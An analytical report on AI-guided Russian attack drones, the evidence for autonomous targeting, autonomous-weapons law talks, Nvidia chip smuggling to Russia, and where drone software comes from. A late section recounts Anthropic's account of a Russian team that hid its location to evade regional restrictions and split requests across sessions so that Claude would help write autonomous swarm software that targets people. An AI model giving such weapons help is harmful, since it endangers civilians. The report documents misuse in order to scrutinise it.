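Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators told The New York Times that the drone had been flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. They said its onboard model had been trained to recognise propane tanks, but the drone did not reach any. The Insider, a Russian exile news site, relayed that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station and exploded close by. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*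 described the same event as a crash into a wall.

### What examiners found

As TechRadar pointed out, no independent laboratory had confirmed by early July which chip the AI Molniya used. The New York Times partly filled that gap. Ukrainian officials showed its reporters two largely intact Molniyas that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed a small Nvidia computer in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that these were Jetson Orins, the module also found in the S-71M missile, but denied selling them in Russia.

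The module was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read its contents. They reported finding terrain images for visual navigation and code showing what kinds of object the system was trained to recognise and attack. The lack of encryption is odd because the drone had a circuit meant to keep examiners out. The builders may have relied on the explosive instead, or they may have been rushing an experimental version into use.

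The published findings have had different amounts of outside scrutiny.

| Finding | Who has examined it | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin in two recovered Molniyas | Ukrainian specialists and New York Times reporters | Nvidia, from photographs |
| No antenna for an operator | Ukrainian specialists | Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones |
| No radio signals from the group of six | Ukrainian side | None published |
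| Terrain images and target categories | Ukrainian specialists | None published |
| Computer in the drone that killed three people | Ukrainian side, though accounts differ | None published |

Meduza reported that the investigators had examined wreckage of the drone that killed the three people and of other Molniyas, but noted that the New York Times article did not show the fatal drone. The Insider wrote that the Jetsons came from the wreckage of "other Russian drones". The fatal drone's warhead had exploded, so its computer may not have survived. If it did not, the claim that AI guided this drone would rest on its resemblance to the two intact ones, the lack of radio signals and whatever fragments the investigators recovered.

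That would still be reasonable evidence, since Russia was launching the same type at the same city in the same weeks. But it would not rule out that this drone was flying to a fixed point by visual navigation and hit a building on the way. A radio-silent drone that missed its coordinates could also leave much the same scene. The strongest evidence would be a flight computer log that recorded an object detected and a dive towards it, but nobody has published one.

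### What the machine decided

The Insider reported that operators had directed the drone to a specific gas station. Meduza explained more generally that an operator programs such a drone to fly towards a specific target, such as a gas station, and that the drone picks its final target there. Some descriptions suggest that the drone made the whole decision. The same Meduza article opened by calling it "guided entirely" by an experimental system, and Gizmodo called it "entirely AI-led".

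This narrower version is better supported. The terrain images imply a planned route, and somebody had to choose where it ended. Beskrestnov also told NV that the drone flies to a "designated point" before it looks for a target. The stored route in a recovered module would help settle the question. A route that ended at a particular gas station would show that people had chosen it, while a route that passed back and forth over a district would suggest that the drone was searching for one.

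Weapons called "autonomous" differ in how much people decide and how much they leave to software. People can choose an area, a site, a kind of object or one particular object, and the software decides the rest. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, Beskrestnov gave an example that leaves much to the software. A crew could send a drone in a given direction, show it what a warehouse looks like and tell it to attack the first one it sees. Drones in a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, described below, had even fewer instructions.

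| Case | What people chose | What the machine chose |
|---|---|---|
| Geran with visual navigation | The coordinates | Nothing but its course |
| Lancet with a target lock | The individual object | How to stay on it |
| Molniya at the gas station, in the narrower version | The gas station and a kind of object | Which object to hit, and when to dive |
| Beskrestnov's warehouse example | A direction and a kind of building | Which building, and so which place |
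| Ukrainian test near Bakhmut | An area | Everything it attacked there |

If the Molniya picked a tank at a gas station that people had chosen, it selected its target autonomously by this report's definition. But a gas station may have only one or two large propane tanks, so the software had little to decide beyond exactly where to strike. In the warehouse example, the same kind of detector could lead a drone to a building the crew did not know existed.

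How much the drone could choose also affects the explanation of how the people died. If a propane tank is five metres long and the camera has a 60-degree lens, with the image shrunk to 640 pixels across before analysis, the tank would be only about 14 pixels wide at 200 metres and about 28 at 100 metres. A drone flying at 72 km/h covers those last 100 metres in five seconds. Software that steers by keeping a detected object in the middle of the picture flies straight towards it and does not avoid a wall beside the flight path. The reported collision fits this kind of steering error, and the choice of target may have worked as the developers intended.

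An operator with working video might have steered around the building, or turned away after seeing people on the forecourt, or might have gone ahead anyway. The crew of a drone without a radio cannot redirect or abort it after launch, but the same is true of a Geran or an artillery shell. The Molniya is new in that its crew also gave up choosing the exact object to hit.

Responsibility differs depending on whether people or the drone picked the gas station. If people picked it, they chose to attack a place full of civilians in the afternoon, and the software explains little about why the attack took place. The law of war already covers that choice, since a gas station is a civilian object unless military use makes it a lawful target. If the drone found the station by itself, the people who launched it chose only a category of target, and nobody considered whether this station was a lawful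 target or how many customers it had.

An August article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argued in general terms that the law requires human judgement about whether a target is military, whether harm to civilians would be excessive and what precautions to take. Commanders stay responsible for the systems they use, but when software selects the target, it becomes harder to reconstruct who decided what and why. In the Molniya case, some record of those decisions exists because the module was unencrypted. The route and the list of target categories show choices that people made before launch.

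### Were these the first such deaths?

According to The Insider, Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026) made a broader claim in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reporting that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Bondar's claim is easier to defend because it excludes soldiers, other countries and undocumented cases.

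Her April 2026 study complicates that statement. She wrote there that Russia had kept developing the V2U, which she considered probably fully autonomous, "despite resulting civilian casualties". The two statements are compatible if those casualties were injuries rather than deaths, or if she considers the evidence about the V2U weaker. That evidence is weaker in one respect, because operators could have picked the targets in Velykyi Burluk through the V2Us' mobile modems, whereas the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for an operator to use.

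The best-known earlier claim concerns Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating troops in 2020. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon and said it had been programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. But the panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 in this mode or publish any recovered software. The maker, STM, said the drone could not attack without an operator's command.

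Another claim, reported in 2022, was that Russia was using an AI-enabled loitering munition, the Kalashnikov group's KUB-BLA, in Ukraine. CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* traced the claim to the company's 2019 announcement, which vaguely stated that the target's coordinates could come from the drone's sensor image. Many readers took this to mean that AI found the target. CSIS argued that Kalashnikov would have advertised such a feature if it had worked.

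A Ukrainian test has a stronger claim to being first, although the victims were soldiers. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone manufacturer told New Scientist that autonomous drones had killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), the operation involved ten quadcopters instructed to destroy whatever they encountered. Futurism's *Dawn's Uncertain Light* reported that each would search an area for about ten minutes and then attack, with no video link. A piloted drone later flew over and confirmed the hits on the soldiers and a truck.

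That account comes from the maker of the drones, who may want to advertise them, and nobody else has published evidence for it. It is more credible because he described an action that exposed his own side to criticism and gave a specific place and result. If it is accurate, Ukraine used software to choose human targets well before the gas station strike, and with much less human direction.

Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (not the regional head, Ivan Fedorov) said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza. No deaths from those tests had been reported by late August. Beskrestnov told Gwara Media that Ukraine had started using AI to search for targets before Russia did, but that Russia had expanded its use faster by putting it on its cheapest drone.

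### Moscow's response

Russian news sites treated the antenna-less Molniya as a success. Life, which receives money from Russia's digital development ministry, presented it on 1 July as proof that the arms industry was making drones more effective and less vulnerable to jamming. Lenta.ru reported in a headline that a Molniya had attacked a target without a pilot. Both sites were repeating Beskrestnov, so their reports add no independent evidence about how the drone worked. The reports appeared five days before the gas station strike.

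Neither Meduza's nor The Insider's account of the New York Times investigation includes a reply from the Russian government. Little can be inferred from the lack of a denial, because Russia rarely discusses individual strikes in detail and routinely denies aiming at civilians. No Russian developer has publicly described the software on the AI version.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, set out its objections to autonomous weapons in 2021. Its definition covers any weapon that, once a person has activated it, attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The user does not choose the specific object and may not know exactly where or when the attack will happen. Unlike a Geran flying to coordinates, the Molniya meets this definition in both versions of the story, because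 a detector trained to recognize propane tanks is such a profile.

The ICRC's main objection is that software replaces human judgement when someone's life depends on it. The people who use such a weapon may be unable to predict what it will hit, and the ICRC also considers it ethically unacceptable for a machine to decide to kill a person. It therefore asked states to ban weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and weapons that target people. For the rest, it proposed limiting the types of target, the area and duration of an attack, and use where civilians are present, and requiring human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off.

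The ban on targeting people might not cover the Molniya, since its reported targets were objects, but the ICRC's proposed limits would. The ICRC wants targets restricted to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missile launchers, which would exclude a propane tank at a city gas station. The Molniya's lack of a radio protects it from jamming, but the ICRC's rules would also forbid this because no one can supervise the drone or switch it off.

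In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Governments have been discussing these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any member can block them. Russia has argued that the existing laws of war are enough. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly supported further consultations by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, North Korea and Belarus against.

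*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

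The drafters will have to decide how much a person must choose. A rule requiring a person to pick each object would allow a Lancet's target lock and forbid the Molniya's reported method. If the rule required a person to pick only the place and time, the drone at the gas station might comply, and the attack would be unlawful only because of the place people had picked. Either rule would be hard to enforce, because a Jetson and a camera can support both methods, and a developer can switch between them by loading new software.

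## How foreign chips reach Russia

The Nvidia computers in the V2U and the Molniya reached Russia despite an American embargo. On 5 December 2026, MOT, the investigative team of the Finnish broadcaster Yle, published an analysis of customs data on how Nvidia products get there. Russian companies had bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since February 2022, according to nra.lv's *"Nvidia" komponenti nonāk Krievijā, neskatoties uz sankcijām, tostarp no Somijas* (2026), a Latvian summary of the investigation. Most of the goods were already on EU or US sanctions lists when the sellers exported them. Nvidia does not ship to Russia, so the goods came through intermediaries.

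English-language reports usually give the total as at least $108 million. This looks like a conversion of the rounded euro sum, since BlackSeaNews' *Обладнання Nvidia постачали до РФ за участі фінських компаній* gives both "over €100 million" and "about $108 million".

### More than 300 sellers

More than 300 companies supplied the goods. Most are registered in China, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Yle* (2026), and other deliveries went through the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia. Several passed through EU countries, including Finland, and at least one left from Turkey. TechSpot reports that some of the Russian buyers supply the arms industry directly.

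Most of the 300 companies appear only once in the records, so Russian buyers may be using companies set up for a single deal. A government can sanction a company only after noticing it, which is too late to stop the first shipment, though it may stop a second. The EU or the US has sanctioned nearly 80 of the companies, about a quarter.

But Yle counted only Nvidia goods, so its count does not distinguish established traders from companies that exist for one sale. A Chinese electronics trader that sent one box of Nvidia cards may have sent hundreds of boxes of other brands. A sanctions listing would hurt such a trader far more than it would hurt a single-sale company, because the trader has a business to lose.

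If Nvidia goods follow the pattern that Conflict Armament Research (CAR) found in its tracing, the 300 sellers get them from a few large distributors. That pattern is one reason governments now hold such distributors more responsible.

### The two Finnish companies

Luminor, a logistics company in Vantaa, near Helsinki, delivered Nvidia chips from Finland at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Prosecutors have charged Luminor's chief executive, Gabriel Temin, with violating sanctions, and he denies the charges.

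In January 2024 prosecutors charged Temin with aggravated sanctions offences. Finnish customs suspected that his companies had exported goods worth more than €3 million, including thousands of drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Finland charges businessman who sold military goods to Russia* (2024). That March a court gave him a nine-month suspended sentence, the first in Finland for breaking the sanctions on Russia. The Moscow Times' *In First, Finland Sentences Businessman for Violating Sanctions Against Russia* (2024) reported that the conviction concerned only industrial tools worth about €4,500, which had gone from Germany to Russia.

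The drone charges failed for lack of evidence. According to Duane Morris' *Finland* (2024), a law firm's note on the verdict, the customer was in Kazakhstan and the prosecution had only circumstantial evidence that the drones had stayed in Russia on the way. Goods sent overland from Finland to Kazakhstan normally cross Russia, so a lawful delivery and a diversion can look the same at the Finnish border.

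The EU and the United States had also sanctioned Temin himself by the time of the verdict, according to the Kyiv Independent. It is unclear whether the charges Yle mentions belong to a new case or continue the old one, so the 2024 verdict does not show whether Luminor broke the law by supplying Mayak.

The second company, Finnlife, is based in Pyhtää, on Finland's south coast. It was the forwarding agent for another delivery to Mayak, a role that usually means handling customs papers and arranging transport. The delivery carried Nvidia computer equipment from Turkey to Russia, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026). Petryszyn's *Rosja kupiła sprzęt NVIDII za ponad 100 mln euro mimo sankcji* (2026) adds that Finnlife had worked with Luminor on trade with Russia and already had Mayak as a customer.

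Finnlife's owner told MOT by email that the company had not violated sanctions, that customs authorities in EU countries had cleared all its freight, and that the goods were not on sanctions lists. His reply does not fully answer the questions about the Turkish shipment. Goods sent straight from Turkey to Russia need not pass through EU customs, but EU sanctions bind EU companies wherever the goods travel. Sanctions on a buyer can also apply to unlisted goods, so the legal position depends partly on when the EU sanctioned Mayak and under which rules. The accounts of Yle's findings mention no charges against Finnlife.

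### What the total covers

Yle's $108 million total covers all Nvidia products, so it is a poor guide to the number of Jetsons. That sum would buy about 430,000 Orin Nano developer kits at Nvidia's price of $249, or about 400 AI servers at the price in a 2024 case that TechSpot describes.

In one case, an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months. Of these, 998 contained Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor for training and running large AI models. The servers were worth around $300 million, or about $270,000 each. Indian trade rules allowed the exports.

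The Indian sale alone was worth nearly three times Yle's total for almost five years, so that total cannot include the whole sale. The paperwork probably described the servers as Dell products, so a search for Nvidia goods would have missed them. If so, the Nvidia hardware in Russia is worth well over €100 million.

Official figures for other chips have similar gaps. In Russian customs data, imports of Intel processors fell by 95 percent in 2024, yet the Russian computer maker Rikor said it bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30 percent more than in 2023. An industry executive suggested that the word "processor" was often missing from the records.

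Even so, Nvidia accounts for a small part of Russia's chip imports. Russia imported more than $1.7 billion of American and European chips in 2023, according to customs records that Bloomberg reviewed. Yle's Nvidia total averages about $23 million a year, a little over 1 percent of that amount.

Much less Nvidia hardware has turned up in wreckage. *Yle probe finds 300+ firms shipped $108 million of Nvidia chips* (2026), a news digest by AIAIAI.FYI, reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has identified nine Nvidia components in Russian drones and cruise missiles. The agency's database had 6,107 components from all makers at the end of September, so nine would be about 0.15 percent of them. But one entry can represent a computer from a single prototype, like the MS001, or a type of computer that a factory fits to drones every day, so the count doesn't show how much of the trade ends up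 in weapons.

Some of the rest is clearly data-centre hardware. RBC-Ukraine also cites an investigation by Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel about computer hardware, into H100 and H200 processors that shell companies had sent to Russia through China. When supplies in China ran short, the intermediaries tried to order from an independent American IT company, which refused because it feared prosecution. These processors use far too much power for a small drone, but they could be used on the ground to train its software.

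### The S-71M as a dating test

Customs records give the date of a shipment but rarely link it to a weapon. The S-71M "Monochrome" missile, however, contains a part that must have reached Russia after the embargo. Russia launches the missile from Su-57 fighters or S-70 Okhotnik combat drones. HotHardware describes it as a hybrid of a cruise missile and a loitering munition, with a range of 300 km and a 250 kg warhead.

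Defence Intelligence of Ukraine announced on 12 August 2026 that it had found a Jetson Orin in the missile. According to HotHardware, the marking TE980M-A1 corresponds to the 16-gigabyte Orin NX, the fastest version of that module. Nvidia now rates it at up to 157 trillion simple operations per second.

This model cannot have been bought before the war, because it went on sale a year after Nvidia closed its Russian offices, as OODA Loop noted.

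The part was made at least three years after the invasion, which strengthens the case, although reports disagree about the exact date. TechSpot says investigators dated it to March 2025, while HotHardware says the markings show that the processor was packaged in October 2025. The disagreement may come from how chipmakers write dates. Many stamp a four-digit code for the year and week, so "2510" would mean the tenth week of 2025, which was in March. Someone who read the last two digits as a month would get October. If March is right, about 17 months passed between the module's production and Ukraine's announcement that it had been found in a missile wreck.

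Ukrainian military intelligence identified the computer, and Nvidia did not dispute the identification when journalists asked for comment. The agency said only that the computer "may indicate" the use of AI. HotHardware reports that analysts think it probably processes images from the Honpho TS130C-01, a Chinese camera also found in some Gerans, to detect targets and adjust the missile's course until impact. No recovered software has confirmed this.

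### Nvidia's position on resale

When asked about the S-71M, Nvidia said, as it had about the MS001, that Jetson Orins are consumer-grade products and not available in Russia. It added that many resellers offer used Jetsons and that it "cannot track products after they are sold". Nvidia said it will "take appropriate action" if it finds that a customer is violating US export controls, which is vaguer than its 2025 promise to cut off offending distributors. It did not answer Yle's question about how it keeps its products from reaching Russia.

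Under US law, an exporter's duty when selling an ordinary electronic part depends largely on what it knows or has reason to suspect. NEWSru.co.il overstates this duty when it writes that the law requires Nvidia to check who finally buys its products. Nvidia is right that it usually cannot see a resale. A drone maker could buy a developer kit from a student through an online marketplace without Nvidia or its distributor knowing.

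Jetson modules carry serial numbers, so Nvidia and its distributors should be able to identify a module's first sale from their sales records. Component tracing could start there, as it does for other makers' parts. Nvidia has not said publicly who first bought the module in the S-71M.

The emphasis on used goods also fits poorly with a part made in 2025, which had little time to be used and resold. It fits the V2U even less well. If Russia was launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day, as Beskrestnov estimated, and each carried a Jetson, it needed 900 to 1,500 modules a month. Buying that many one at a time from previous owners would be slow and unreliable, so the builders more likely bought them wholesale.

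Some researchers have proposed chips that report their own location, which would address the gap Nvidia describes. Most of those proposals are for data-centre processors, which are far larger and more expensive than a Jetson.

### KB Navis and Morion

The trading companies serve Russian manufacturers that need a steady supply of parts, such as KB Navis, which develops satellite-navigation equipment, and Morion, which makes quartz oscillators. The oscillators vibrate at a very steady rate and act as electronic clocks. A navigation receiver calculates its distance from a satellite by timing a radio signal. The signal travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so even a tiny timing error matters. Radios and radars also need a stable frequency.

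Both companies shifted their imports towards China and Hong Kong, as did Russian industry in general. Kossek and Stewart (2024), in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, found that Hong Kong and China had become Russia's main electronics suppliers since the invasion, but that most of the electronics still had Western brands. Russian buyers had changed sellers much more often than they had switched to other chips. Kossek and Stewart also found signs that buying had become more expensive and complicated, which they took as evidence that the controls were working.

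The cost matters, but a government cannot tell from it whether a particular purchase from Hong Kong broke any rules. In *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*, the Bank of Finland economists Korhonen and Simola (2024) study such shifts by comparing the exports that Russia's trading partners report. They call the change "trade diversion", meaning that Russia buys from countries without sanctions instead of countries with them. Export-control officials use "diversion" differently. If Morion buys a Chinese component from a Hong Kong company, it may only have found a new supplier, but if the same company sells it an American chip, the sale will often violate US rules, which still apply to American goods after they leave the United States. Trade statistics usually record both sales as exports from Hong Kong.

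Companies like Morion also make it harder to count the foreign parts in a weapon. Morion's oscillator counts as Russian because Morion made it, even if the company imported some of what went into it.

### The Kh-69

Russia appears to have succeeded at import substitution in the Kh-69, a Russian air-launched cruise missile. Of the missile's parts made in 2021, 29 percent were Russian, compared with over 90 percent of those made in 2023 and 2024.

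The Russian share of the whole missile may be below 90 percent, because a missile assembled in 2024 can also contain older foreign parts from stock. Suppose it has 100 parts, of which 60 date from 2021 and 40 from 2024. If 17 of the older parts and 37 of the newer ones are Russian, the Russian shares are 28 and 93 percent, much like the reported figures, but 46 of the 100 parts are foreign. Russian parts are also more likely to have recent dates because they reach the factory quickly, while an imported chip may spend months with intermediaries.

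The count can also omit foreign parts if Russian factories destroy their markings, because investigators cannot date an unmarked chip. A share of parts does not measure their importance, since a Russian connector counts as much as an American processor.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), reconfigurable circuits like those in the Lancet's Zynq chip, are among the hardest parts to replace. The Insider's *Poor man's lend-lease* reports that Russia still imports them for missile and drone navigation, and that the American firms Intel and AMD make most of them. In 2020, two years before its broader chip embargo, the United States banned their export to Russia for military purposes without a licence.

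Other Russian missiles contain imported parts. The August 2026 update to the Ukrainian database included foreign components from the homing seeker of the Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile. The agency concluded that Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech components. But its database leaves out Russian parts, so it cannot show how much Russia has replaced.

Missiles and drones seem to differ even after these corrections. Delays and old stock affect counts of missile and drone parts in the same way, yet CAR found a much smaller share of Russian parts in drones.

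### Why missiles could use Russian parts and drones could not

The number of weapons is probably the main reason. The Shahed drones in CAR's sample averaged about 100 components each. At that rate, the estimated 4,700 drones that Alabuga made in the first eight months of 2024 required almost 60,000 components a month. A factory that made 50 missiles a month with as many parts in each would need only 5,000. Russia's small chip industry can supply the missile factory more easily than the drone factory.

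Price also gives Russia a reason to buy foreign chips from Chinese traders, especially for drones that succeed mainly because they are cheap. If Russian versions cost $50 more per part, using 100 of them would add $5,000 to the price of a weapon, an increase of 1 percent for a $500,000 missile but about 17 percent for a $30,000 Shahed.

Russian missile makers have bought from domestic military-electronics plants since Soviet times, and their designs reflect what those plants can produce. The Shahed drone, by contrast, came from Iran with circuit boards built around foreign chips, and volunteers built the first Molniya drones with ordinary civilian electronics. Replacing a chip often means redesigning and retesting the board around it. That work is easier to justify for a missile that stays in production for years than for a drone that changes every few months, though Kupol did replace the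 Iranian flight controller in its Garpiya drone with a simpler Russian board.

None of these reasons explains why the S-71M, an expensive missile from the established Russian design bureau Sukhoi, has an American computer and a Chinese camera. Russian plants can make many of the simpler components a missile needs, such as connectors, power circuits and older processors, but the Orin chip is made with a Samsung production process far beyond anything available in Russia.

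Russian firms have designed more capable processors but relied on foreign factories to make them. Baikal Electronics used the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC until TSMC stopped serving it in 2022. The substitution in the Kh-69 is therefore weak evidence that Russia could replace a Jetson. A new missile that uses machine vision can need more imported technology than an older design, even when its other parts are Russian.

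## Where the software comes from

A Jetson module comes without software for flying a drone or recognising a truck, so the weapon's builder has to add it. Customs officers cannot stop the builder from downloading it. Much of the software is free, and AI companies now sell access to models that can write a good part of the rest.

### The DronDoc team

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced that a group in Russia had used Claude to write software for attack drones that pick their own targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the group as a small team of freelancers who did both civilian and military work. Anthropic judged that the group was not a state body, although it had ties to a regional university with a research centre linked to the Russian Academy of Sciences. Anthropic could not verify the members'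 claims that they had money from Russia's defence ministry and two state technology programmes.

The team called its project "DronDoc" or "Serafim" and began work in mid-May 2026. It wanted a swarm of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot normally steers using video from a nose camera. With Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the team wrote software that shared information among the drones and kept the swarm working when some failed. Other parts of the software steered a drone to its target by camera, gave the order to detonate, and used radio signals to estimate where enemy drone pilots were. A small language model on each drone decided whether to attack, keep watching or return.

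According to Anthropic, DronDoc's onboard model could select a target and trigger the detonation without human approval, and one of its target classes was "person". The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would therefore cover DronDoc, whereas the Molniya's reported targets were objects.

Anthropic reports no flights or combat use. The team ran its software in simulation and loaded some of it on to circuit boards, which is far short of a working swarm. Kronshtadt, an established drone maker with state contracts, began promoting a swarm of up to ten small drones in 2021. Two years later it announced that it would develop swarm-control software with another manufacturer. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had fielded the Kronshtadt swarm, and Ukrainian soldiers whom CSIS asked could not confirm its use.

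Anthropic is the only source for the DronDoc case. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) relayed the company's account. Anthropic has not published the code or the conversations, and it has an interest in showing that it polices its products. But unlike outside investigators, it could read what the team asked Claude to do, and it admitted that its own model had helped design a weapon.

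### What the ban achieved

Anthropic found the project through its own investigations into suspected weapons development but has not said what first drew its attention. The team had hidden its location to get round Anthropic's regional restrictions, and eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to it had done only ordinary freelance work. Code that keeps a moving object centred in the picture is as useful for a wildlife camera as for a weapon, so a single request may reveal little. In Anthropic's weapons cases generally, users also spread their work over many sessions to hide its purpose.

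Anthropic banned the accounts, used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and has recently introduced new filters for requests about weapons. The team had already saved the code in its own files, so the ban could only stop further help. Anthropic acknowledged the same limit in a case from Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system ran on local computers with other models, and banning the consultant did not affect it.

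How much a ban hinders a team depends on what else can write the code. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compared several models in simulation. Each had to write software to fly a small drone into a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away. The simulation marked the vehicle in the first camera image. Each model had twelve launches and could revise its code between them.

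Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 percent of launches. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, hit it on 15 percent. With the vehicle moving at road speed, the rates fell to 47 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 1.6 percent for Kimi K3. Camouflage, evasive driving and decoys defeated almost every attempt by every model.

A team that lost Claude and switched to Kimi K3 would have had much weaker help, at least on this task. The gap may matter less in practice, because the models in the test worked alone, without the internet or any library of finished solutions. None used a trained detector, which a human team would download. Anthropic therefore treats the results as a lower bound. But the simulated pictures were far simpler than real video, so code that worked in the test might fail over a real road.

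### Free flight software

Two free flight-software packages, ArduPilot and PX4, run on many makes of flight controller. Hobbyists, universities and companies use them, and anyone may read and change the code.

The best-documented military use is Ukrainian. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the drones that attacked Russian air bases in June 2025 flew with ArduPilot. *开源软件+商用硬件，成就俄乌战场“AI无人机* (2026), an article in the Chinese aviation newspaper 中国航空报, reported that the software could keep the drones stable when the link to the pilot was slow or broke. It added that journalists at a European arms fair in June 2026 found ArduPilot on Ukraine's Flamingo cruise missile, which has a warhead of more than a tonne.

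The evidence for Russia comes from a Cube Orange, a flight controller made by the Australian company CubePilot, which examiners found in March 2026 in the wreckage of a Russian attack drone called the Klyn. The board runs ArduPilot or PX4, and its newer version costs about $220 to $280. It was the first Cube Orange known to have been found in a Russian drone. A newspaper report attributed its rarity to export controls, which prevent Russia from buying the boards in bulk through normal channels. No account of the Klyn seems to identify its software, so Russia's use of ArduPilot or PX4 on the drone is an inference, though a strong one.

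The rarity of the Australian board is weak evidence of how common the software is, because ArduPilot also runs on cheaper boards, including Chinese ones. An examiner has to read the controller's memory to identify the software, and most published teardowns list only parts.

No published account seems to identify either package in an Iranian weapon. Conflict Armament Research's work on North Korean weapons examines parts, which do not show what software ran on them. The closest documented case comes from northern Yemen, most of which Iran's Houthi allies control. Anthropic found that a group there had used Claude to adapt an open-source autopilot for a guided rocket with a computer of the kind found in phones. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic did not name the autopilot or say that the group was Houthi.

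### Recognition models and Nvidia's tools

There is better evidence that Russia uses free recognition models, since Ukrainian examiners reportedly found the YOLOv5 detector on captured V2Us and Molniyas.

The standard download of YOLOv5 recognises 80 kinds of everyday object, such as people, cars, trucks and boats. It has no category for a tank, a howitzer or a propane tank. A developer who wants it to find one of these has to train it further on labelled pictures. According to Militarnyi, the code recovered in Zaporizhzhia could recognise petrol station infrastructure, so its developers must have done this kind of training.

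Iran may have used a free model, but this is unconfirmed because Ukrainian military intelligence did not say which recognition software the MS001 Shahed carried. Nobody appears to have publicly identified a recognition model from a North Korean weapon.

Nvidia supplies the tools that make such models run quickly on its chips. The main one, CUDA, lets a programmer split a calculation among a graphics processor's many small computing units. It is free but works only with Nvidia hardware. The Chinese newspaper considers CUDA and the built-in graphics processor the Jetson's chief advantages over cheap hobby computers such as the Raspberry Pi.

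No published analysis of a Russian or Iranian weapon seems to list the Nvidia software on board. The V2U, the Molniya, the S-71M, the MS001 and the Klyn still very likely use Nvidia's CUDA, because programs that run a neural network on a Jetson's graphics processor nearly always do. Examiners found a Jetson TX2 in the Klyn, the same older module as in the early Lancet. CUDA use is less certain in the Lancet, because its Zynq chip could have processed the images instead.

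Drone makers have alternatives to Nvidia. 中国航空报 describes a 2026 Ukrainian paper that compared small computers for drones by size, weight, power use, speed and cost. The researchers preferred two American products, Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano and Google's Coral Dev Board Micro. The Coral board weighs 40 grams and draws 1.5 to 3 watts, which suits drones of less than 2 kg. Both sides in the war also use Raspberry Pi computers and similar Chinese boards, which can run the same free detectors, but more slowly.

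### How little computing a detector needs

A downloaded detector already responds to edges, wheels and other common shapes. Adapting it to new objects takes fewer pictures and fewer repetitions than training one from scratch.

Training a small detector on 10,000 pictures, shown 50 times each, takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. This assumes 16 billion operations to process a picture once, and three times that to train on it. The table compares this with larger jobs, assuming a good gaming card that achieves 10 trillion operations per second, about an eighth of its rated speed.

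| Job | Operations | Time on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a downloaded detector | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 40 minutes |
| Training the same detector from the beginning, with 100,000 pictures shown 300 times each | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 40 hours |
| Training a large general-purpose model | 10²⁵ | About 32,000 years |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a level the leading models exceed. Adapting the detector takes about 400 million times less computation than that. If the team used ten times as many pictures and doubled their width and height, the job would grow 40-fold but still be about ten million times smaller than training a model at the threshold.

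Russia's AI strategy aims to raise national computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ operations per second) by 2030, Bondar reports. If the strategy counts operations in the same way as the table, training a model at the EU threshold would take more than four years at the lower capacity and about four months at the planned one, with every computer working on nothing else. The shortage of computing capacity helps to explain why Russian developers adapt foreign models such as Llama and Qwen for government and military use instead of training their own from scratch.

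The DronDoc team needed little computing power of its own and rented a graphics processor to train its recognition model. But it used a coding model that Anthropic had trained on far larger computers. A shortage of data-centre chips in Russia therefore matters less as long as Russian developers can rent or download foreign models.

### Pictures, tests and stolen software

Good pictures of targets are harder to get than computing time. The DronDoc team took combat footage from Ukraine off the internet and sorted what it showed into "enemy" and "friendly", so it didn't need its own reconnaissance drones. Labelling also takes little work. If each of 10,000 pictures contains three objects and marking one takes ten seconds, one person can finish in about 83 hours, or two working weeks.

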